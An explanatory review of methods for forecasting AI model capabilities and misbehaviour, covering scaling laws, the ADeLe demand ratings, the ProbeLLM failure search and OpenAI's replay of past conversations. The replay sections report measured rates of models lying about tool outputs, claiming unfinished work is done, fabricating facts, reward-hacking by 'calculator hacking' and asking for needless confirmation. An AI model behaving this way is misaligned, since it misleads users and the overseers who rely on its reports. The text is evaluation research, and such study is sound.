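Scores can also fall as models get larger and then recover at still larger sizes. OpenAI's report gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI had not registered a forecast for this task, but extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

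### Wrong answers matter too

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines another reason that multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. It starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between this value and computing power was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions.

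They then divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the available answers, as multiple-choice scoring requires. After this, only about 40 per cent of questions still had such a high correlation. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

This happens because the probabilities of the wrong answers change too. A larger model might double the probability of the correct answer from 2 to 4 per cent while raising that of a wrong answer from 1 to 5 per cent. Its loss on the correct answer has improved, but it now gets the question wrong. The Brier score is smoother than accuracy, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it had nearly the same weakness, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

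### How often simple formulas fit

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved linearly with a suitably transformed loss. The fit was close for 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. As the loss improved, scores on the other 28 tasks fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to reveal a clear curve, or showed no trend.

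Small changes in the setup could also alter the trend. To compare models trained on different text collections, researchers have to measure their losses on the same sample. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When the sample was web text, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models. When the sample was computer code, the order reversed.

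They also compared ten tasks that both research projects used, and showed three where the trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

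The 39 per cent figure describes how well one kind of formula fits one set of models, so it isn't the success rate of all forecasts. Scores that jump may fit an S-shaped curve, for example, although such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. The result does show that a developer should check how a particular test's scores scale before relying on a forecast of them.

### Better forecasts in 2026

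*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu, trained on the records of 144 training runs. Given the first 20 per cent of a new run, NeuNeu forecasts later test scores from the scores so far and from the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true future loss.

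NeuNeu's 80 per cent prediction ranges were also nearly calibrated, containing 77.6 per cent of outcomes. It remained more accurate than the formula on models with up to 12 billion weights, although it was trained on runs of models with at most about one billion. About 90 per cent of its advantage came from learning from earlier scores instead of assuming a formula. A developer has no such scores before a run starts, so NeuNeu is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to begin one.

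*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how to forecast abilities that small models barely have. The researchers gave models varying amounts of help and found that accuracy rose smoothly with more help, even for models that scored near zero without any. A formula fitted to both model scale and the amount of help can forecast how a larger model will score without help. A standard formula fitted only to the same models' scores without help overestimated the larger model's score.

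In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 released models and six tests to estimate how high models score for a given amount of pretraining, the first stage of training. For each level of computing power, they estimated a score that 98 per cent of models should not exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models under the boundary was within two percentage points of 98 per cent.

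On a difficult maths test, however, later models kept exceeding the boundary. For models with 13 billion weights, the estimated boundary on this test rose from 3 per cent for the earliest models to 94 per cent for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Accounting for computing power also made the boundaries only modestly more accurate. Their average error in coverage across all six tests was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored computing power. Zhang and colleagues made these checks only at levels of computing power found in both periods, so the checks provide little evidence about a model larger than any yet released.

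Small experiments can be more informative when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes or designs differ. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two transformer designs on several tasks and found the same pattern. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially in their test scores, so the pattern needs checking in each case.

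The same 2026 study by Lourie, Cho and colleagues explains that scaling laws from very small models often fail because these models are highly sensitive to training settings, such as how far each step changes the weights. The researchers fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they couldn't estimate a reliable law. With 256 combinations, they could forecast the loss of models about ten times larger. Beyond that range, small sampling errors grew, and laws fitted to different samples of runs diverged.

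### Asking a language model to forecast a training run

A developer can also show a language model the beginning of a training run and ask it to predict the rest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested eleven language models this way on 682 public runs. They gave each model the first 20 per cent of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code. A perfect forecast received a skill score of 1, and a forecast that repeated the last observed value received 0.

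On loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, meaning its error was about a third of the baseline's. The best curve-fitting program scored 0.62 with no information about the experiment, so using a language model made little difference. The gap was wider on the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15, worse than repeating the last value. On runs that individual users had logged sparsely, even Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.31.

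Language models were most useful when they had information that wasn't in the curve. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed by a code change, which took effect only after the first 20 per cent of training. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run that was ahead at the 20 per cent mark was right only 46 per cent of the time. In another experiment, showing GPT-5.6 Sol the curves of three related runs cut its error by 39 per cent.

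The models were much worse at predicting which runs would fail. The test used 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones. When a failure was 2 per cent of the training budget away, the two strongest language models rated the failing run as more at risk than a healthy one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it was 10 per cent of the budget away, the language models did so 61 to 67 per cent of the time.

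The researchers also tested monitors that were allowed up to one false alarm for every five healthy runs. At that limit, language models caught at most 36 per cent of failures, and a simpler statistical method caught 41 per cent. Only one monitor caught more, and it tracked a quantity that the researchers had used to label 38 of the failures. All of these were failures of the training process, so the results don't show whether a language model could predict that a finished model will promise forbidden refunds.

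### Human forecasts of test scores

Before GPT-4's release, one outside forecaster estimated its loss and used it to predict the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The forecast was 79.4 per cent, above the existing record of 75.2 per cent, but OpenAI reported 86.4 per cent. One miss is weak evidence of a general tendency to underestimate progress. However, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, concludes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is also substantially underestimating progress.

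### Why pretraining loss is no longer enough

Forecasts based on pretraining loss work best when later training has little effect on a model's abilities. This was a reasonable assumption for exam questions in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The assumption that pretraining loss predicts a model's scores is weaker for newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining were already close to the boundary for fully trained models on knowledge tests, but well below it on maths and following instructions. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's maths score after pretraining, so two models with the same pretraining loss may end up with very different scores. The effect of this extra training is also difficult to predict, as the lower skill scores on reward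 curves suggest.

A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses for each answer, which increases if it writes a longer chain of thought or tries the same problem several times. If it solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts, 20 independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution 64 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts are especially useful for programming, where software can often test each one and pick one that works.

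A developer could therefore correctly forecast a 5 per cent success rate and still underestimate what people will do with the model. A useful forecast must include how much computation each answer may use. For a dangerous ability, the developer should assume that a determined user will use far more computation than an ordinary customer.

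## Predicting which tasks a given model will fail

A developer can test a trained model to measure its average score. But if a retailer's model gets 90 per cent of test questions right, the retailer still doesn't know whether to let it answer a particular customer's question, such as whether the warranty on a reconditioned kettle covers the plug.

A task's difficulty predicts a language model's failures less reliably than a person's. Someone who can work out compound interest can usually add two prices. GPT-4o, however, correctly answered a multiple-choice question about how to serve a lawsuit on a university in another state, although human raters had rated the question at the top level for specialist knowledge. It failed a geometry problem that they had placed at a middling level, which was to find how far a triangle's centre of gravity moves when one corner is reflected across the longest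 side.

Both examples come from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which shares authors with *Predictable artificial intelligence*. A 2024 *Nature* paper on larger and more instructable models had already described the problem in older systems, finding no range of easy tasks in which the models stopped making errors. As Zhou and colleagues summarise it, people's predictions of AI systems' performance also become less reliable as they become more capable.

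Failures look less disordered if we rate a task's difficulty separately for each ability it requires. The lawsuit question requires a lot of legal knowledge and no geometry, so a model that is strong in law and weak in geometry will pass this "hard" question and fail the "easier" geometry question.

### Rating the questions

The *Nature* paper's method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or picking out relevant information, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75 per cent for a multiple-choice question with four options.

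The scales run from 0 to 5, and the top level has no upper limit on difficulty. The levels are based on how people perform rather than on how current models perform. A group of 1,000 people should have a better than 95 per cent chance of including someone who answers a level 3 question correctly. For a level 4 question, the same chance requires a group of 10,000.

GPT-4o rates each question's demands using written rubrics, which give three sample questions for each level. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same paper, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. One medical question got a 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, and a 4 for knowledge of natural sciences. It got a 3 for logical reasoning, reading comprehension and how unusual it is, and a 0 for spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge and understanding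 other people's minds.

### Measuring the model

The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions. For each scale, they calculated how often a model succeeded at each level. A question counts towards a scale only if none of its other demands is higher, so the medical question counts only towards applied sciences. Without this rule, a model's failures in medicine could make it look bad at reading. To the success rates they fitted an S-shaped curve, like those that convert a loss into a test score:

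P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k again sets the steepness, and a is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. The version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. If k were 1, it would get 79 per cent of questions right at level 3, 57 per cent at level 4 and 33 per cent at level 5.

Unlike an average score, an ability doesn't depend much on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 got 62 per cent of the natural-science questions right, but Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 questions hundreds of times would lower that average to below 40 per cent without changing the curve or the ability of 4.3.

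The 18 abilities make up the model's profile. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to write a chain of thought did better at reasoning, picking out relevant information, and understanding people's minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

### From a profile to a probability

Suppose that a model has an ability of 4.3 on every scale and is given the medical question. With k at 1, the curve gives it a 33 per cent chance of meeting the demand for applied science, 57 per cent for natural science, and almost 99 per cent for each demand of 0. Forecasting whether the model will succeed requires a rule for combining these probabilities. If the rule is to take the lowest, the forecast is a 33 per cent chance of success.

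Zhou and colleagues tried several kinds of average over the 18 probabilities and the chance of guessing correctly. The one that best separated successes from failures takes the fourth root of each number, averages the roots and raises the result to the fourth power. If the model has no chance of guessing correctly, this gives our medical question a 68 per cent chance of success. That seems too high for a model that probably lacks the medical knowledge. The result is high because the many easy demands outweigh the demand for medical knowledge.

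Their main predictor therefore learns from data how to weigh the demands. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. They trained a separate forest for each model, using the 19 numbers for each question and a record of whether the model answered correctly. Training took four seconds on a laptop processor.

They compared it with two predictors that work from the question's text. One converts the words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and feeds those to a random forest. The other is a small Llama model trained to read a question and predict success. Training took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model. They tested the predictors on new material by withholding whole tasks from training, and then whole benchmarks.

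The table gives two results for each test, averaged over the 15 models and weighted toward the more capable ones. The first is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen task the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. The second is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, in percentage points.

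| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84, error 1.1 | 0.81, error 2.2 | 0.75, error 3.7 |
| Embeddings of the text | 0.81, error 3.2 | 0.74, error 4.7 | 0.48, error 11.4 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84, error 4.3 | 0.79, error 7.5 | 0.69, error 12.1 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama model ranks questions as well as the demand levels do, but predictions from the demand levels are better calibrated. On new benchmarks, the demand levels give both better ranking and better calibration. The simplest baseline, which predicts the evaluated model's average score for every question, has an AUROC of 0.5 in all three tests.

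Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account for general readers, reports that the method is about 88 per cent accurate on new tasks. That figure matches the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC does not measure the share of predictions that are correct.

The retailer should look at the last column. None of the 63 tasks is customer service. The questions come from exams, competition mathematics, chemistry, medical calculation, logic puzzles and similar sources, according to the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

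In that column, much simpler descriptions of a question do nearly as well. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, a predictor using that rating alone reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. A predictor using six of the 19 numbers reached 0.74 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.75 using all 19. The main reasons to use the full set are therefore that it can explain a failure and that a different model or benchmark may depend on different scales.

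A predictor that used only unusualness, length and guessability still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks. None of these is an ability, so a good part of the predictability of failure comes from how the benchmark's questions were written. The effect of unusualness also fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that models do worse on rare tasks.

### Do newer models fail more predictably?

Among the 15 models, all from early 2025 or before, the stronger ones aren't always easier to predict. On familiar tasks, the AUROC was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for the reasoning model o1. On new benchmarks, it was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 got 84 per cent of the whole set right, which leaves few failures to learn from.

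If a model were fully reliable on easy questions, its success curves would start near 100 per cent. The curves of early models often start far lower, and Zhou and colleagues suggest reading that value as a model's basic reliability. The starting point is an extrapolation, though, because no question in the set has a demand of 0 on every scale.

A small increase in demand level can also sharply reduce a model's success rate. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights scored 61.8 per cent on the easier set of the OlymMATH mathematics benchmark and 13.3 per cent on the harder set. The easier questions mostly require level-3 reasoning and the harder ones level 4, which is roughly this model's ability level. Microsoft reports that GPT-5 improves on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but its performance still declines as demands rise.

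### Asking people, or asking the model

There is little evidence that the manager could reliably guess which questions the model will get wrong without using the rubrics. Zhou and colleagues cite an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people forecast GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance. They also cite work by Vafa and colleagues, which found that people generalising from earlier interactions with a model tended to overestimate how well it would do next, particularly with larger models and when the stakes were high.

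This is what we'd expect if people judge a model as they would a colleague. A manager who sees the model draft a flawless letter about consumer law may trust it to count the days left in a 30-day return period, because a person who could write the letter could also count the days. But a language model's success with the letter is only weak evidence that it can count the days correctly.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, cited in the *Nature* supplement, people couldn't reliably tell from a language model's explanations whether a statement was correct. Longer explanations made people more confident whether or not the model was right.

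A model can also be asked to predict its own failures. Kadavath and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in 2022. They asked a model for the probability that a given answer was correct, and they trained models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly before considering any particular answer. The retailer would want the first kind of estimate for holding back doubtful replies, and the second for passing questions to staff before the model replies. Xiong and colleagues explored a third approach, which is to ask the same question several times and treat agreement as confidence. This takes several times the computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

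An outside predictor may forecast a model's failures more accurately than the model's own confidence does. According to Zhou and colleagues, Schellaert and colleagues found this with predictors trained on results from more than 100 tasks. That comparison predates the newest models, whose confidence may be more or less accurate. The retailer could check which forecast is better for its own model by scoring both on a few hundred old questions.

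### Searching for failures

All these methods forecast success on questions that someone has already chosen. A developer may also want to find kinds of questions that no one has thought to ask. ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates that search.

The search starts from questions in an existing benchmark. A language model with web search and a programming tool writes new questions and works out the correct answers. The model under test then tries to answer them. In one mode, the search looks for topics unlike any tried so far. In the other, it makes small changes to a promising question, such as replacing a name or a date, to see whether the failure recurs.

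To choose which question to build on next, the software gives each candidate a score:

score = failures / tries + β × √(log(tries at the parent question) / tries)

The first term favours questions whose variants often cause failures. The second favours questions the search has hardly explored, and β sets the balance between the two. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent question has had 40 tries. A candidate with 12 failures in 20 tries scores 0.81. One with a single try and no failure scores 0.96, so the search explores it first. If it has produced only one failure after five tries, its score drops to 0.63 and the search returns to the first candidate.

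Next, the software groups the failures using GPT-5.2's description of each error, so that the questions in a group share a similar kind of failure and not merely a topic. It then gives a language model some typical failures from each group and some borderline ones, along with the questions most similar to the borderline failures that the tested model got right. The language model uses these examples to describe the weakness and where it stops. For the retailer, a description might be "miscounts return periods that run past the end of a month, but not those within one". Huang and colleagues report that the method finds a broader and more detailed set of weaknesses than fixed benchmarks or earlier automated searches.

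In these searches, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 50 to 68 per cent of the questions and Grok 4.1 Fast failed 35 to 47 per cent, depending on the starting benchmark. Because the search targets failures, these percentages partly measure how well the search works.

Suppose that 1 per cent of customers' questions concern orders paid in two currencies, and that the retailer's model fails 60 per cent of those and 1 per cent of all others. Customers would see a failure rate of about 1.6 per cent. A search in which four fifths of the questions concerned two-currency orders would produce a failure rate of about 48 per cent. To estimate the rate customers would see, the retailer would have to know how often they ask each kind of question and test the model on a fresh random sample of each kind. Even then, the retailer would miss weaknesses that the search never reached, including any in tasks without a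 checkable answer, which ProbeLLM leaves out.

### Who sets the demand levels

ADeLe's forecasts depend on ratings by a language model, GPT-4o, whose systematic errors may be built into the scales. Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample and settle their differences over several rounds. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. However, the human check covered only 900 of nearly 290,000 ratings.

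GPT-4o's individual ratings can be far off. On a question about the results of fertilisation, human raters put the demand for applied-science knowledge at 0 and GPT-4o put it at 4. The forecasts don't seem to depend on such errors. The predictors were about as accurate when DeepSeek-V3 supplied the ratings, and AUROC fell by only about 0.03 to 0.05 when a much smaller Llama model did. GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters also had almost no overall correlation with its own failures, although there were too few ratings to rule out a modest effect.

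### What happens after an update

Zhou and colleagues build each model's profile from that model's results alone. The profile therefore doesn't depend on which other models exist, but each new model has to be tested before it can be profiled. They didn't test whether a profile still predicts a model's failures after an update.

How much a profile shifts probably depends on what the update changes. The two largest Llama models have similar profiles despite a large difference in size, whereas training a model to write a chain of thought raises several reasoning scores. If the supplier updates the retailer's model overnight, it is safest to test it again. Retesting takes less work with a reduced set of 6,179 questions, which gave nearly the same profiles as the full set.

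### Ability and willingness

The retailer still couldn't use a good profile to predict forbidden refunds. Issuing a refund of 900 pounds takes little reasoning or knowledge, so its demand levels are low and any capable model could do it. Whether the model will do it depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice.

The success curve can't simply be reused for these, because it relies on success becoming rarer as demands rise, and none of the 18 scales rates anything that would predict rule-breaking in the same way. A rubric would have to rate how strongly a situation pushes the model towards breaking a rule, for instance by how insistent the customer is or how much easier the task becomes if the model ignores the limit. Someone would then have to check that violations become more common as the rating rises. Zhou and colleagues invite others to extend the rubrics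 in this direction, and *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of their co-authors, also treats propensities as a future extension. Until someone builds such scales, the retailer can infer from a higher ability score only that the model is capable of breaking more complicated rules.

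## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

A developer can measure how often a model misbehaves by testing it in the situations it will meet after release. A company that already runs an older model has records of such situations. The retailer could take last month's chats, cut each one off just after a customer's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the forbidden refunds. It wouldn't need a rubric for how likely each situation is to lead the model to offer a forbidden refund, because the chats come from real customers and include each kind of situation roughly as often as it occurs.

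OpenAI's deployment simulation replays past conversations through an unreleased model. Williams and colleagues developed it because conventional safety tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, provide little evidence of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary conversations.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers randomly select users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the selected message and delete the rest. The new model then writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.

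The third step is an automated audit, which searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that no one was tracking. If it finds any that matter, the researchers add them to the list of known kinds. They then finalize the grader's instructions for every kind on the list and run the grader over all the replies. If it flags 40 replies in 100,000 for some behaviour, the forecast for that behaviour is 40 per 100,000. In the fifth step, after release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

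Each simulation covers only one reply. The earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model, and the user never responds to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve their estimates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write a chain of thought before answering. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. If a retailer connected its own chat service to an OpenAI model, its traffic would be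 in the last group, so the published rates don't describe its customers' conversations.

The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search or claiming to be working in the background. The grader also read the model's chain of thought when judging those nine.

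### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI could already use its "challenging prompts" for this, a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The set covers nine of the harmful-content categories. Williams and colleagues compared it with replaying past conversations on those nine categories for the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

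In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). The simulation's one mistake was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate changed little, the simulation got the direction right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

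Extremist content accounts for much of the gap. No model produced any in response to the challenging prompts, so those prompts indicated no change at each release, and the researchers counted all three ties as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 cases, and the challenging prompts were right in 7. Nine of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI already had those models' outcomes when it ran the simulations.

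The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* presents the 92 per cent as the result for all 20 categories, but across all 20 the simulation was right in 84 per cent of cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The challenging prompts have no comparable figure because they don't cover 11 of them.

### Predicting the rate

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across the three releases and 20 categories. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

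On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, only slightly higher than the 0.87 from repeating the GPT-5.2 rates. Both correlations are high because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that puts the common ones high and the rare ones low will correlate strongly with the outcomes.

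The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and errors are factors.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 rate | Error of "no change" | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
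| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256 | 281 | 259 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 3.2 | 21 |

The best result is in the first row. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the output of its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5 per cent of the new rate. A developer who assumed no change would have missed the increase. But the rate of fabricated facts barely changed, and there the old rate was a much better prediction of the new one than the forecast was.

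These two categories nearly cancel out in the formal comparison with "no change", because the likelihood score gives most weight to common behaviours. The simulation scored worse than "no change" overall, but it would have scored better if the researchers had left out fabricated facts, so the result is weak evidence about the method in general.

Williams and colleagues had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the "no change" forecast look worse than it was. The simulation therefore seemed better on average, though not by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.20). Their published correction removed this advantage (p = 0.66). They also corrected a mistake in the forecasts based on challenging prompts. The simulation was still ahead of those forecasts (p = 0.047), but they don't count this as confirmation because they made the correction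 after seeing the outcomes.

The table gives the revised forecasts from April 2026. The researchers made them without seeing the outcomes, but they used a simulation they had improved after GPT-5.4's release, so these forecasts couldn't have informed the decision to release the model. The forecasts OpenAI filed before the release were not significantly better than assuming "no change" or using the challenging prompts.

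### Calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues call GPT-5.1's tendency to do arithmetic in its web browser as if it were searching "calculator hacking". They classify it as reward hacking, which would make sense if training had rewarded the model for using its search tool. Typing 17 × 23 into the browser counts as using the tool, even though the model hasn't looked anything up. The user may also trust the answer more because it seems to have a source.

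Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. Their audit found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the behaviour before release, but it ran this test afterwards, when it already knew about the behaviour. Calculator hacking was also the most common form of misalignment in GPT-5.1, and so among the easiest to find. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

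Their largest error was in forecasting the rate of the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2. In a sample of 700,000 replies, that is about 250 cases instead of the expected 12. A developer that knows about a misbehaviour and has a grader for it can still badly misjudge how common it will be.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated service differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things than with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 both on conversations users had with GPT-5.2 and on conversations users later had with GPT-5.4 itself.

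Suppose the grader flags 20 replies per 100,000 in the first simulation and 30 in the second, and the real rate is 60. The two simulations differ only in the conversations, so the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.5. The second simulation and the real service use the same model and mix of conversations, so the remaining factor of 2 comes from the simulated environment. Together, the two errors make the forecast too low by a factor of 3. If the real rate were 20, the errors would cancel and the forecast would be right by luck.

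For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software but can't control what users ask.

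The forecasts also depend on which past conversations are replayed. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover a wide range of uses. They later found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

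A developer can also cancel out some of the environment's error by simulating both the old model and the new one. The simulation undercounted harassment in both models. It gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 38 per 100,000, compared with a real rate of 56, and GPT-5.4 a rate of 37, compared with a real rate of 63. Because the two simulated rates are so close, reducing GPT-5.2's real rate by the same small proportion gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the outcome than 37. For non-violent crime, however, this adjustment would have made a nearly perfect forecast worse.

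### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts from replayed conversations but describes the method as experimental and warns of sometimes significant biases. By July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had more confidence in the method and had begun comparing simulations of the old and new models, as in the harassment example.

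For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies and that harmful responses about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. It also predicted that the model would falsely claim to have finished a task about 30 per cent less often. OpenAI counted a change as significant if one that large had less than a 10 per cent chance of arising by luck. It didn't adjust for testing many categories, so if it tested 20, luck alone would produce about two significant changes.

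To check the environment in advance, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. A developer can run this check before release, but it doesn't measure the effect of a change in what users ask.

OpenAI did not score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much that it considered a comparison unfair. Every improvement to the method creates this problem, because a forecaster builds a track record by using the same method repeatedly. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. The behaviour may have gone, but an earlier version of the simulation missed about 95 per cent of it in GPT-5.4.

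### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replay is harder with agents, because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. By the time a developer replays the task, the files have changed. Giving the unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, since it might delete real data during the test.

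Williams and colleagues instead had another language model make up the tools' responses. If the agent requests a list of files, this tool simulator writes a plausible list. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The original agent used GPT-5.4, and they replayed the tasks with GPT-5.5.

A language model can't guess the contents of a particular file, so the simulator was given access to the original conversation and could repeat a real response if the new agent took the same action. It also had a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands. It could search a database of past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to network services.

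To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation of a task and a simulated one in random order, and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick it half the time. It picked the simulated version in 11.6 per cent of cases without the extra help, and in 49.5 per cent with all four kinds of help. The second result shows only that this judge, with the instructions they gave it, couldn't tell the difference. For later models, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it picked the simulated version about 42 per cent of the time. Some of the shortfall from 50 per cent may come from differences between the old and new agents' styles rather than from unrealistic tools.

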